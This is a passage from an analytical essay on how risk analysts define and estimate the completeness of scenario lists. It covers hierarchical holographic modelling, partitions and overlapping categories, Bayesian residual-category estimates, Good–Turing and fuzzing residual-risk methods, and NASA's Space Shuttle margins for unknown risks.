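7. **Safeguarding against missing critical items.** The team checks the chosen remedies against the scenarios it filtered out earlier.
8. **Operational feedback.** The team uses experience from applying the method to improve the earlier phases.

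The published case concerns what the US Army calls operations other than war, such as peacekeeping and disaster relief. Haimes says the team built a diagram of the host country from Army doctrine, case studies of earlier operations and brainstorming, and used Kosovo as a test bed. The HHM had 265 subtopics, which a decision maker can filter down to the 5 to 15 most critical.

This is sensible for a commander who has to decide what to worry about first, but adding up only the remaining scenarios can understate the total risk. Suppose the 265 entries were separate scenarios with equal damage, and the analyst kept 15. If each of the 250 discarded scenarios were a tenth as frequent as each of the 15, together they would make up more than 60% of the total frequency. If each were a hundredth as frequent, they would still make up about 14%.

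The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the scenarios. The example table for phase five in the Virginia report has probability bands of under 1%, 1% to 2%, 2% to 10%, 10% to 50% and over 50%. A failure with a 5% probability falls in the middle band. If the analyst splits it into ten causes of 0.5% each, all ten fall in the lowest band and may disappear from the list, even though the total danger is the same.

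Phase two is the most worrying for completeness, because it removes scenarios for reasons unrelated to their severity. In the Virginia report's sample classification, terrorism belongs to senior officials and local snow removal to district staff. A district engineer's list would leave out terrorism, which is fine if a senior official's list includes it. But a scenario will be missing from every list if each office assumes it is somebody else's responsibility, even though it was in the original diagram.

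Lamm's worked example shows how much filtering can remove. It uses fictitious data for an Army division's exercise, so it is not evidence about real threats. Lamm filters part of the full diagram from 92 entries to 50 and then to 21, merging duplicates such as "complacency", which had appeared under both organisational errors and sociological factors. The first cut removes "terrorists", "foreign governments" and "disgruntled employees", and the second removes "thrill seekers" and "hacker groups and individuals". The remaining 21 entries include viruses, satellites and a lack of qualified staff, but no attackers of any kind. Someone who saw only the final list might conclude that the team had never considered attackers.

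In Haimes's water-utility case, the diagram contained 60 sources of risk to the computers that controlled the pumps and tanks of a city of 10,000 people. The managers were most concerned about a disgruntled employee, so the analysts narrowed their study to one intruder who gets in through a dial-in connection. One expert supplied the probabilities for the event tree. The analysts calculated that, in the worst 1 in 100 outcomes, the attack would cut the water flow by an average of 99.5%. This figure may be useful for deciding how to protect the dial-in connection, but it isn't the city's overall risk of losing its water, because it leaves out most of the 60 sources and anything missing from the diagram.

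Haimes, Kaplan and Lambert anticipate part of this problem. They describe filtering as "a precursor to, rather than a substitute for" considering all the risk scenarios, and in phase seven the analyst brings back the discarded ones. In the tank example, the analyst might filter out "the tank stays empty" as a minor nuisance. The company then deals with the leaking supply valve by adding a second valve, which the operator closes by hand before going home. If the operator forgets to open it the next day, the pump has nothing to pump and the tank stays empty. The second valve has made a discarded scenario much more likely, and the analyst can catch this by checking the old list.

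That check works only for scenarios that were once on the list. The Virginia report also advises the team to review whether it has overlooked any risks and to expect new ones as the project develops. This is sensible, but it means the same people are searching for scenarios again, probably with the same blind spots.

### Separate diagrams for attackers and defenders

In *Adaptive Two-Player Hierarchical Holographic Modeling Game for Counterterrorism Intelligence Analysis*, Haimes and Horowitz adapt HHM to opponents who plan their attacks. A Blue Team defends against terrorism and a Red Team plans an attack, and each develops its own view of the problem. The teams look for vulnerabilities, which are states of the target that an adversary could exploit. The Blue Team then works out what surveillance might give warning of an attack. Haimes and Horowitz demonstrate the game with a food-poisoning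 scenario.

We can also apply Kaplan's reading to the Red Team's diagram, where success means that the attack works. Each box is then something the attacker needs, such as access to a building or an accomplice on the staff, and the defenders can try to prevent it or at least watch for it. This can help them find scenarios even if they haven't fully described their own success, because the Red Team may rely on a condition that the defenders never thought to write down.

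Analysts in the game also use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to update a scenario's probability as intelligence arrives. They can use the probability of one scenario to revise that of another as well. These updates could help them notice that a scenario they had considered remote is becoming more likely, but can't raise the probability of a scenario that neither team has included.

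Both teams use the same modelling tools so that analysts can compare and combine their results. Haimes and Horowitz expect teams with different values, skills and experience to produce different models, and suggest using the differences to choose a better mix of people. This seems right, so the Red Team's membership matters a great deal. If both teams consist of engineers from the same university, close agreement between their diagrams may only reflect their shared training. A scenario on the Red diagram with no counterpart on the Blue one is more informative, because it shows the defenders a specific gap.

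Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that different methods of scenario structuring can produce different sets of scenarios for the same problem. They don't see this as a problem in practice, but they call it "a bit awkward conceptually", because the 1981 definition makes the set of scenarios part of the risk itself.

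## What does it mean to partition the space of scenarios?

Suppose two analysts both know that the tank can overflow because the sensor fails or because the supply valve leaks. One sorts the overflows by cause, and the other by where the liquid goes. They agree on every fact about the tank but list different scenarios. Under the 1981 definition, the risk is the set of triplets, so they have apparently found two different risks for one tank.

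Kaplan and colleagues dealt with this in 2001 by replacing the analyst's list in the definition with a "true" set of scenarios, "native to the problem at hand", which stays the same whichever method the analyst uses. Fault trees, event trees and HHM produce different approximations of this set.

Kaplan and Garrick had already treated the risk curve similarly in their 1981 paper. They regarded the staircase built from a list of scenarios as "a discrete approximation to a continuous reality" and took the smooth curve through it to represent the actual risk.

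The older wording is still used alongside the new. Garrick (2001), in *The Starr/Garrick Special Symposium on Quantitative Risk Assessment*, reports that the triplet definition was "undergoing refinements" to make it more rigorous, but the draft principles for practitioners in the same document still define risk as the answers to the three questions, without referring to an underlying set. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, in a 2025 paper for the Hoover Institution, bases quantitative analysis on "a complete set of known failure scenarios", a standard that an analyst can meet while still missing unknown scenarios.

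### The underlying set and its parts

In ordinary set notation, let Ω be the set of every course of events that could happen in the problem, and let ω be one of them. For the tank, a single ω gives one fill in full detail, including the level at every moment, what the operator did and where each litre went. Nobody could list them all, so the analyst divides Ω into categories S_0, S_1, ..., S_N, where S_0 is success. The division is a partition if

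S_0 ∪ S_1 ∪ ... ∪ S_N = Ω

S_i ∩ S_j = ∅ whenever i ≠ j

The first line makes the list complete, because every course of events falls into some category, and the second makes the categories disjoint, because none falls into more than one. A usable list must also be finite so that the analyst can finish it. The 1981 paper contains all three ideas, though in different places.

Analysts attach likelihoods to the categories because a single ω is usually too specific to have a useful one. The chance that a pipe breaks with a hole of exactly 3 centimetres is zero, but the chance of a hole between 2 and 4 centimetres may be greater than zero. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018) note in *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories* that analysts can sometimes cover infinitely many scenarios by integration, which adds up the contributions over a continuous range. An analyst with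 a good model of hole sizes therefore doesn't have to sort them into small, medium and large.

A list can meet all three conditions and still give a misleading risk curve. Here are the two analysts' overflows per 10,000 fills, with invented figures for where the liquid goes and what it costs.

| Cause | Stays in the yard ($1,000) | Reaches the stream ($50,000) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fails and operator misses the alarm | 8 | 2 | 10 |
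| Supply valve leaks overnight | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The analyst who sorts by cause assigns each cause its average damage, $10,800 for the sensor and $20,600 for the valve. The analyst who sorts by destination uses $1,000 for one destination and $50,000 for the other. Each list covers all 30 overflows exactly once, and both give an average loss of $52 per fill. But the first analyst's curve ends at $20,600, so it omits the $50,000 losses that occur in one fill in a thousand.

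The first analyst could avoid this by giving each cause a range of possible damages, which Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition allows. Or the analysts could combine their lists into the four cells in the middle of the table, which mathematicians call the common refinement of the two partitions. Each cell has only one level of damage, so the curve is correct.

An analyst's list can therefore be a poor approximation to the true set, either because it leaves out courses of events or because it groups together ones that do very different amounts of damage.

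### When categories overlap

Suppose a plant's list has two entries, floods at 0.010 per year and power failures at 0.008 per year. Floods that cut the power occur at 0.005 per year, and they fall under both headings. The frequency of trouble of either kind is

0.010 + 0.008 − 0.005 = 0.013 per year

An analyst who simply adds the two entries gets 0.018, which is 38% too high.

The overlap is this large because floods cause many of the power failures. If the two were unrelated, the chance of having both in the same year would be only about 0.010 × 0.008 = 0.00008, and adding the entries would cause almost no error. Analysts often add the probabilities of rare events, which is reasonable as long as the events don't share a cause.

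The cleanest fix is to split the list into floods that leave the power on (0.005), floods that cut the power (0.005) and power failures without a flood (0.003). An event tree makes this split automatically because it branches first on whether there is a flood and then on whether the power fails. The split also gives the combined event its own damage estimate, which it needs because a flooded plant that can't run its pumps may suffer much more damage than one that is only flooded or only without power.

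An easier repair is to count each event only under the first heading that fits. If floods come first, they account for 0.010 and power failures for the remaining 0.003. If power failures come first, they account for 0.008 and floods for 0.005. The total is 0.013 either way, but a manager who saw only the first version might decide that power failures were too rare to justify a backup generator. Power failures occur 0.008 times per year when those caused by floods are included, and the generator could help in all of them.

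This matters for HHM because its perspectives overlap on purpose. An HHM diagram is at best what mathematicians call a cover of the set of failures, meaning that its boxes together include every failure but aren't disjoint. The union of the boxes in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling (HHM) into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* is still a valid set, because a union contains each course of events only once. But adding up the boxes' frequencies would count any overlap more than once. A diagram with 92 head-topics, like Lamm's for the US Army, has 4,186 pairs that might overlap, and an analyst has to deal with the overlaps before adding the frequencies.

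Overlap can also hide a missing scenario. Suppose the plant's list leaves out fires, which occur at 0.005 per year and never coincide with floods or power failures. The correct total is then 0.018 per year, the same total the careless analyst got by adding the rates of floods and power failures. Anyone who checked the analyst's total against the plant's accident records would find close agreement and might conclude that the list was complete.

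### Coarse and fine partitions

"Success" and "not success" already form a partition, because every course of events belongs to one of them and none belongs to both. For the tank, if overflow is the only failure that counts, about 997 of every 1,000 fills are successes and about 3 are not.

Those two numbers might be enough for an insurer who has long records from many similar tanks and knows the average cost of an overflow. They are almost useless to an owner choosing between replacing the sensor and replacing the valve. And if the tank is the first of its kind, there are no records from which to estimate the 3 in 1,000, so the analyst has to build the figure up from smaller parts, such as the sensor's failure rate.

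The hard part of making the partition finer is thinking of the right yes-or-no questions. Once the analyst has them, combining the answers is mechanical, as with the eight combinations for the tank, although thirty questions can give over a billion categories.

Work on nuclear waste repositories separates these two tasks. Analysts start from a list of "features, events and processes", the factors that could influence how the buried waste behaves over as long as a million years. Tosoni and colleagues give an example with twelve factors, such as groundwater flow and the state of the waste canisters. If each could take three values, there would be 3¹² = 531,441 combinations. They say that analysing every combination is achievable with enough computing power. But more computing power would not reveal factors missing from the list. Identifying every relevant factor is "an extremely ambitious goal",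 and some in the field think it is impossible.

They also give five measurements with target ranges. For example, the buffer, the protective material around the canisters, should stay between −4 °C and 100 °C, and the pressure on a canister should stay below a limit. Each measurement is either inside or outside its range, so they divide the possible futures into 2⁵ = 32 categories. The repository meets every target in only one of these. Tosoni and colleagues suggest that a set of scenarios could count as comprehensive if it covers every scenario in which the repository misses at least one target.

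Thirty-two categories are few enough to go through one by one, and a designer learns much more from them than from "not success". If the buffer gets too hot, the designer knows which part to work on before anyone knows why it overheated. But the scheme assumes that the waste stays contained whenever the repository meets all five targets. If waste could escape even then, that escape would fall into the only category marked safe.

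Analysts often lose completeness when they replace a coarse category with a list of causes. For example, an analyst who replaces "the tank overflows" with "the sensor fails and the operator misses the alarm" unknowingly drops overflows with other causes, such as a leaking valve. Dividing overflows into those caused by the sensor and those with other causes would keep them all on the list, though without explaining the second group.

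When failures are fairly common, the coarse category can be used to check the fine one. Suppose the analyst knows only about the sensor and predicts 2 overflows in 2,000 fills, but the company has recorded 6. If the prediction were right, there would be less than a 2% chance of seeing 6 or more. Either the sensor and operator fail more often than the analyst thought, or something else is making the tank overflow. The company can discover this discrepancy without knowing anything about the valve. The check is much weaker for core melts and other disasters too rare to have left much of a record.

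Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2019), in *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, propose that analysts stop refining the list of scenarios when the remaining uncertainty is small enough to judge conclusively whether the system is safe. Suppose the plant counts as safe if serious accidents occur less than 0.020 times per year, and the listed scenarios add up to 0.013. If the analyst can show that all other scenarios add at most 0.004, the plant passes and further searching won't change the verdict. If they might add 0.010, the total could exceed 0.020, and the analyst can't yet say whether the plant is safe. The rule seems sensible because it ties completeness to a decision, but it requires an upper limit on the total frequency of scenarios that nobody has identified, which is much harder to justify than the arithmetic.

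### Is there a "true" set?

Kaplan and Garrick insisted in 1981 that risk is relative to the observer. They disliked the phrase "perceived risk" because it suggests there is also an absolute risk, which on inspection "always ends up being somebody else's perceived risk". Twenty years later, they and Haimes wrote about a "true" set of scenarios that doesn't depend on the analyst's method, and it isn't obvious how this fits with the earlier view.

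The 1981 paper is less relativist than its mailbox example suggests. Kaplan and Garrick call their fuller definition "absolute" and "objective" in one respect, because two rational people with identical evidence must assess the risk identically. They took this from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who argued that probabilities should depend on a person's information and not on their personality. Kaplan later described how to apply the idea to a group of experts. The analyst asks about the value of some parameter, gets the experts to agree on a list of evidence, and applies Bayes' theorem to each item to produce a single probability curve for the group.

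But this procedure starts with a parameter that somebody has already chosen. It could help a group agree on how often the tank's sensor fails, but not on whether to sort overflows by cause or by destination. Two rational analysts with the same evidence might choose differently. If the list is part of the risk, they have assessed the risk differently, and the 1981 claim to objectivity fails. Taking the list out of the definition preserves that claim, which is probably the best argument for the 2001 change.

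The two papers are compatible if the set of possible scenarios is independent of the observer but the likelihoods depend on what the observer knows. The man with the rattlesnake in his mailbox could reasonably think a bite extremely unlikely, but a bite was still possible, so on the 2001 view a list of scenarios without it was a poor approximation.

We still need to define what "could happen" means. Using Kaplan and Garrick's thought experiment of repeated trials, we could define the true set as everything that would eventually appear in the records of those trials, whether or not anyone had predicted it.

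Someone still has to decide which conditions stay the same from one trial to the next. If every trial begins with a snake in the mailbox, the records will include many bites. If each trial uses an ordinary Los Angeles mailbox, they will include very few. If every trial begins with an empty mailbox that nothing can get into, they will include none, so the bite won't be in the true set.

A problem therefore determines its set of scenarios only once somebody has stated the problem, including where the system ends and how long the analysis runs. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) makes the time horizon explicit by adding it to Kaplan and Garrick's three questions. The tank's overnight leak belongs to the set only if the problem covers the night. The set is less independent than the word "true" suggests, but its independence is enough to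 solve the original puzzle, because the two analysts of the tank were working on the same problem and so were approximating the same set.

No analyst can measure how far a list falls short of the true set of scenarios, because nobody can inspect that set. We can still use it as a standard for comparing some lists. If the valve really can leak, adding the leak to a list brings it closer to the true set, even if we have no idea how much else is missing.

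Derbyshire (2026) raises a more basic difficulty, drawing on the economist G. L. S. Shackle. Some decisions are experiments that nobody can repeat, because making them destroys the existing possibilities and creates new ones, so the thought experiment with endless trials doesn't fit them very well. A defender of the true set could reply that Ω contained the new possibilities from the start. Even if it did, that wouldn't help analysts find possibilities that nobody could have described at the time.

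Jensen and Aven's view that analysts invent harmful events, and don't simply search for them, is also compatible with a true set of scenarios. People could invent scenarios while the system determines which of them can occur. An engineer who invents a new way to make the tank overflow still has to check that it would work.

Some risk theorists avoid the dispute by leaving scenarios out of the concept of risk. They regard risk as uncertainty about an activity's consequences and their severity, and they treat scenarios and probabilities as tools for describing it. On this view, the two analysts of the tank have described the same risk in two ways. But a decision maker still has to rely on some description, and can ask what it leaves out.

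In the 2014 conference paper *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues instead tie the triplets to a formal theory of choice. They argue that treating risk as a separate concept gives up the support that decision theory provides. In that theory, a decision maker chooses between options whose consequences depend on the state of the world. Borgonovo and colleagues show that each scenario in a triplet corresponds to an event in decision theory, which is a set of states. The set of all states corresponds to Ω, and the analyst's list of scenarios is a partition of it.

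The theory also requires the same states to apply to every option, whether that is leaving the tank as it is or adding the second, hand-operated valve.

| State of the world | Leave the tank as it is | Add the second valve |
|---|---|---|
| Old valve seals, operator would remember to reopen the new one | Normal | Normal |
| Old valve seals, operator would forget | Normal | Tank stays empty the next day |
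| Old valve leaks, operator would remember | Overflow | Normal |
| Old valve leaks, operator would forget | Overflow | Tank stays empty the next day |

An analyst who studied only the existing tank would have no reason to ask whether the operator would forget a valve the tank doesn't have. Comparing the options raises that question, which is an advantage over starting from a single success scenario, at least when the analyst knows what the options are.

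Borgonovo and colleagues also account for the observer. In the most general version of their framework, the decision maker is unsure which probability model of the world is correct and assigns probabilities to the models based on the available information. Two people can share a set of states and disagree about all the probabilities, which is close to the reading that reconciles the 1981 and 2001 papers.

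But the decision maker has to supply the states, and the theory provides no way to check them. The four rows in the table are complete and disjoint, since the old valve either seals or leaks and the operator either would or wouldn't remember. Suppose again that fuel seeps into the reservoir, on a day when the old valve seals. That day still belongs in one of the first two rows, but the table lists the result of leaving the tank alone as "Normal". When a list is a partition, a scenario that nobody thought of always falls into one of its categories, quite possibly the one for success.

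## How can scenarios nobody has thought of be given a frequency?

An unforeseen scenario adds nothing to the estimated risk if it sits unnoticed in the category for success. The "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick added to their list in 1981 gives such scenarios an entry of their own, s_(N+1):

R = {(s_i, p_i, x_i)}, i = 1, 2, ..., N + 1

Adding a residual category makes the list logically complete, but they admit that it looks like a trick at first. They argue that it turns an emotional question, "what about the things you haven't thought of?", into the quantitative question of what probability the analyst should assign to that category. The analyst can then look for evidence, as with any other category, and always has at least the fact that no scenario in the residual category has happened yet.

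### Working through the 1981 estimate

Kaplan and Garrick, who credit the germ of the idea to P. Bieniarz, recommend Bayes' theorem for this but don't give a numerical example. Suppose similar plants have run for a total of T = 10,000 plant-years, and let φ be the unknown frequency of unlisted scenarios per plant-year. If they strike at random at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−φT). Bayes' theorem then gives

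p(φ | none in T) ∝ p(φ) × e^(−φT)

where p(φ) is the prior, the analyst's belief about φ before looking at the record. A common choice for someone who wants the prior to carry little information is the Jeffreys prior, which for this problem is proportional to 1/√φ. The resulting estimate has a mean of 0.5/T, or 0.00005 per plant-year, and a 95th percentile of about 0.00019. The mean happens to equal the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for all core melts, so a residual category of that size would have doubled the study's total.

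The 0.5 in that calculation comes entirely from the prior. The Jeffreys prior is one of a family of priors proportional to φ^(a−1), and has a = 0.5. After no events, the mean for any prior in this family with a above zero is a/T. A flat prior, which treats all frequencies as equally plausible, has a = 1 and gives 0.0001, while a prior with a = 0.01 gives 0.000001. The calculation fails for a = 0, another standard choice, because that prior puts so much weight near zero that the probabilities can't be made to add up to 1.

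A record of 10,000 plant-years with no unlisted scenarios puts an upper limit on their frequency. If they occurred more than 3 times per 10,000 plant-years, the chance of seeing none would be less than 5%, so an analyst who had guessed 1 in 100 plant-years would have to revise that estimate. Below the limit, two analysts with the same record can still give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

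The entry also needs a damage figure, x_(N+1), and the paper doesn't explain how to get one. An unforeseen scenario at the tank might cause a spill that takes an hour to mop up, or it might poison a river. The analyst can partly avoid this problem by giving each end state its own residual category, such as "core melts from unlisted causes", because the damage from a given end state is roughly known whatever caused it.

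### A count that is always zero

Kaplan and Garrick explain that the count for the residual category is zero at every plant, because if an unlisted scenario had occurred, they would have added it to the list. This is a serious problem for the estimate, because the count stays at zero however many surprises occur. If an industry has a surprise every ten years and analysts add each one to the list, the residual category will still have a count of zero after fifty surprises.

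The term e^(−φT) in the calculation applies only if the count could have been above zero. If the analysts remove every event from the category as soon as it happens, the chance of a zero count is 1 whatever the value of φ. The zero then gives no information about φ, and Bayes' theorem returns the prior unchanged.

The remedy is to fix the list at some date and count later events that were not on it. Suppose three such events occurred in the same 10,000 plant-years. With k events, the mean becomes (k + a)/T.

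| Prior | Mean with no events counted | Mean with three surprises counted |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.00030 |
| a = 0.5 (Jeffreys) | 0.00005 | 0.00035 |
| a = 1 (flat) | 0.00010 | 0.00040 |

With the Jeffreys prior, the estimate is seven times higher than before. The choice of prior also matters much less, because there is now some real evidence.

As a defender of the 1981 method could point out, the three surprises are now on the list and no longer belong in the residual category. How much their removal lowers the category's frequency depends on how many other scenarios it contains. Suppose it began with 100 scenarios, each occurring once per 100,000 plant-years, for a combined frequency of 0.001 per plant-year. In 10,000 plant-years, about ten would occur and move to the named list. The remaining 90 or so would have a combined frequency of about 0.0009, so the zero-count estimate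 of 0.00005 would be 18 times too low. If the category had instead begun with a single scenario of frequency 0.001, that scenario would almost certainly have occurred, leaving the category empty and the estimate too high.

The fact that a scenario has never occurred is evidence that it is rare. But this doesn't much limit the combined frequency of all such scenarios, because there could be a great many of them.

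In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a paper written for NASA, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2016) count three core-melt accidents in 15,080 nuclear reactor-years worldwide up to the end of 2012: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. They attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. At Three Mile Island, the core melted mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a factor the Reactor Safety Study had not included. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that existing risk analyses did not cover.

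Two surprises in 15,080 reactor-years give a mean frequency of about 0.00017 per reactor-year with the Jeffreys prior. The zero-count method would give about 0.00003. The higher figure is more than three times what the Reactor Safety Study estimated for core melts from all causes.

The figure is rough. The study was about American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet plant of a very different design. Deciding what counts as a surprise also takes judgement, since the study's list included loss of cooling but not poor instruments. Both surprises came within the first 4,000 reactor-years. At a constant rate, the chance of that would be only about 7%, so the frequency of surprises probably fell as the industry learned from them.

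The objection to the zero count seems rare in print, even though Kaplan and Garrick state its premise themselves. They replied to a critic, Abramson, in the same journal later in 1981 with *Some Misconceptions About Misconceptions*, and that exchange may have touched on the point.

### Learning from things seen once

Statisticians have an older method for estimating the chance of something that has never happened before. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* describes. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is

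U = f_1 / n

where n is the number of observations so far and f_1 is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If an ecologist catches 1,000 insects and 30 species appear only once, the next insect has about a 3% chance of belonging to a species not yet caught.

To see why this works, suppose we set aside one of the 1,000 insects at random. It would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999 only if it was the sole member of its species in the catch. That is true of 30 of the 1,000 insects, so the next insect caught should have about a 3% chance of being new.

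The method also works with frequencies over time. In the example with 100 unlisted scenarios, about nine would occur exactly once in 10,000 plant-years. Dividing nine by 10,000 gives 0.0009 per plant-year, the combined frequency of the scenarios still missing. Surprises that have already occurred, which Kaplan and Garrick would have moved out of the category, are therefore the best evidence about the scenarios that remain in it.

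Böhme's *STADS* (2018) brought the estimate into software testing. A fuzzer tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any exposes a fault. Böhme treats each input as an insect and its route through the program's code as its species. If no input has exposed a fault so far, any input that does must belong to a species not yet seen. The estimated probability that the next input belongs to an unseen species is therefore an upper limit on the residual risk, the chance that the next input exposes a fault.

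In one trial, Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on a program for handling JPEG images. It generated 973 million inputs, found 5,392 routes and caused no crashes. A related formula, based on the numbers of routes seen once and seen twice, gave an estimate of 5,408 for the total number of routes the fuzzer could ever find. Reactor analysts lack this kind of evidence about the completeness of their scenario sets.

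Risk analysts rarely have anywhere near 973 million observations. If we treat the three core-melt accidents as three observations of different kinds, then f_1 = 3 and n = 3, and the estimated chance that the next core melt will be of a new kind is 100%. If we classify all three as "core melt", f_1 is zero and so is the estimate. Böhme cites a result that the mean squared error of the estimate is less than 1/n. With 973 million inputs, the typical error must therefore be very small, but with three accidents it could be more than 50 percentage points. We could increase n by also counting minor incidents, but then we would be estimating how often new kinds of minor incident occur rather than new kinds of disaster.

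The estimate tends to be slightly too high even when all its assumptions hold. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) introduces an alternative that had a smaller bias for every distribution tested. The error can be much larger when the assumptions fail.

Böhme's method assumes that the probability of each kind of input stays roughly the same throughout the test. Many fuzzers break this assumption by design, because they keep inputs that reached new code and generate more like them. Ten minutes into the JPEG trial, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme's extrapolation predicted 71.7% at fifteen minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. The predictions were much better later in the trial, when the fuzzer was making fewer discoveries. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) developed new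 estimators for cases where the chance of finding a particular error rises during testing.

The Good–Turing estimate also requires independent observations. Suppose an inspector photographs a plant every hour, but its condition changes only about once in 100 hours. Almost every condition the inspector sees will appear in many photographs in a row, so very few will appear just once. The estimate will average no more than about 1%, even if the plant has thousands of conditions the inspector has never seen. *Just Wing It* (2024) proves that for such sequences the error need not shrink to zero however long the record gets, and develops an estimator that does converge.

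Dependence can also make the estimate far too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a hypothetical program in which the hundredth test enters a rarely used part of the code and reaches over a thousand new pieces at once. If each piece counts as a kind, the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme count the tests that contain at least one piece seen only once, instead of the pieces themselves, and the estimate becomes 0.03. On real software, their estimate's median error was a fifth of the standard estimate's. The same correction makes sense for accidents, so an accident that reveals twenty unlisted causes would count as one surprise. Benjamin and colleagues likewise count Fukushima once, although it involved more than one melt, because it had a single initiating event.

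Lastly, the estimate covers only what the observer can observe. A fuzzer that generates only valid image files will never find a crash caused by an invalid one, and a fault that the monitoring software can't detect will not be counted. Similarly, thousands of years of experience from reactors on quiet coasts are a poor guide to tsunamis.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the idea to machine learning. It extends the estimate from conditions that never appeared in the data to those that appeared too rarely for the system to be reliable in them. This seems useful for a system that encounters thousands of situations a day, but the estimate still depends on how someone chose to sort those situations into kinds.

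### The Space Shuttle and NASA's margins

NASA has mostly relied on a cruder method. It finds out how far old estimates fell short and adds a margin of about that size to new ones. Benjamin and colleagues estimate the margin for what they call unknown and underappreciated risks. This group is broader than Kaplan and Garrick's residual category because it includes scenarios that analysts had identified but rated too low.

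The Space Shuttle is their main example. Over 28 years, analysts produced very different estimates of the chance of losing the crew on a single flight:

| Date | Basis of the estimate | Chance of losing the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement, by the firm J. H. Wiggins | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | A similar approach with more use of data, by the firm SERA | About 1 in 35 |
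| 1995 | First in-house PRA, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | An unpublished analysis similar to the 1995 one | 1 in 234 |
| 2003 to 2010 | Full PRAs made after the *Columbia* accident | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

Another group later used the most recent of these models to estimate the risk at each launch, given the Shuttle's design at the time and what people had since learned about it. Their estimate for the first flight, in 1981, was 1 in 12.

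Benjamin and colleagues then repeated the calculation as if the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents had never happened. They replaced the original probabilities of a catastrophic failure of the solid rocket motors and of debris strikes during ascent with much lower present-day values. The resulting risk for the first flight was about 1 in 42, roughly what a thorough PRA might have found in 1981. The full risk was about five times the known risk before *Challenger*'s last launch, the 25th of the programme, and still about three times the known risk before the 87th flight.

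The recalculated figures also come from a model and may be somewhat high. At a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, NASA had only about a one-in-eight chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger* without losing a crew, though it may have been lucky. Benjamin and colleagues report that the earlier successes led to overconfidence, which was understandable after 24 flights without a disaster but not well founded.

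The 1981 method can be applied to those 24 flights. With a Jeffreys prior, no losses in 24 flights give the residual category a mean of 1 in 50 and a 95th percentile of about 1 in 13. The difference between the full and the known risk at the first flight was about 1 in 17, which lies between those two values. The zero was genuine in this case, because no crew had been lost and nobody had moved any accidents to another list. Including a residual category with that estimate would have been much better than leaving it out.

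But neither accident would have belonged in it, because both scenarios had been identified and underestimated. Before *Challenger*, people knew that the rubber O-rings sealing the joints of the rocket motors could fail at low temperatures. Before *Columbia*, they knew that foam falling from the external tank could damage the orbiter. The Shuttle's factor of five is therefore evidence of how far a PRA's total can fall short, but it does not measure how many scenarios were missing.

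The recalculation also shows that risk can rise after a long run of successes. Debris strikes on the orbiter rose unexpectedly when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, after a directive from the federal workplace safety agency, and the recalculated risk went up by about 80%. A constant-rate calculation based on all the earlier flights would not have shown this increase.

Benjamin and colleagues also studied other launch vehicles. For 19 systems introduced between 1957 and 1998, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. The risk for the vehicles they studied most closely typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers removed each cause of failure after it had occurred. Few of these programmes had a PRA, so they had to infer the split between known and unknown risks from the launch records, which makes it less reliable than the split for the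 Shuttle.

They use these findings to suggest margins, expressed as the ratio of unknown and underappreciated risk to known risk. The right-hand column below shows each ratio applied to a hypothetical programme that can accept at most a 1 in 100 chance of loss.

| Kind of system | Ratio | Highest known risk the PRA may show |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights or equivalent, with the risk levelled off | 0 | 1 in 100 |
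| New, but built on familiar technology with little time pressure (Delta rocket) | About 1 | 1 in 200 |
| New, with moderate time pressure, or with heavy time pressure but safety put first (Atlas rocket) | About 2 | 1 in 300 |
| New technology, significant time pressure, and cost or schedule ranked at least equal to safety (Shuttle) | About 4 | 1 in 500 |
| New technology under extreme time pressure, with safety ranked well below cost or schedule (Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets) | Up to 9 | 1 in 1,000 |

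The ratios assume a full PRA, so an analyst who knowingly left out whole classes of accident would need a larger margin. They also depend partly on judgement. Delta's early record suggests a ratio of about 0, because its predecessor, Thor, had already exposed most of the faults. The table still recommends about 1 for a system of that kind, which is sensibly cautious but doesn't follow from the data.

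NASA's interest in this came partly from its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which warned in its 2014 report that the actual risk of the agency's new rocket and crew capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, especially on early flights. Benjamin and colleagues point out that engineers routinely keep a reserve for cost, schedule and mass, but safety policies haven't required one for the probability of killing the crew.

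Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, make the margin part of a Bayesian calculation. They argue that a PRA estimates the probability of failure from known, modelled causes, while the decision maker wants the probability of failure from any cause. They therefore treat the PRA's result as evidence about the total. The two are linked by a completeness factor:

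C = known risk / total risk

C is not known exactly, so it is given a probability distribution. For a new system developed under moderate to significant time pressure, that distribution has a mean of 0.3. In one example, the mean failure probability from the PRA is 0.1, and the analyst's prior for the total failure probability has a mean of 0.3. The updated estimate of the total is 0.32.

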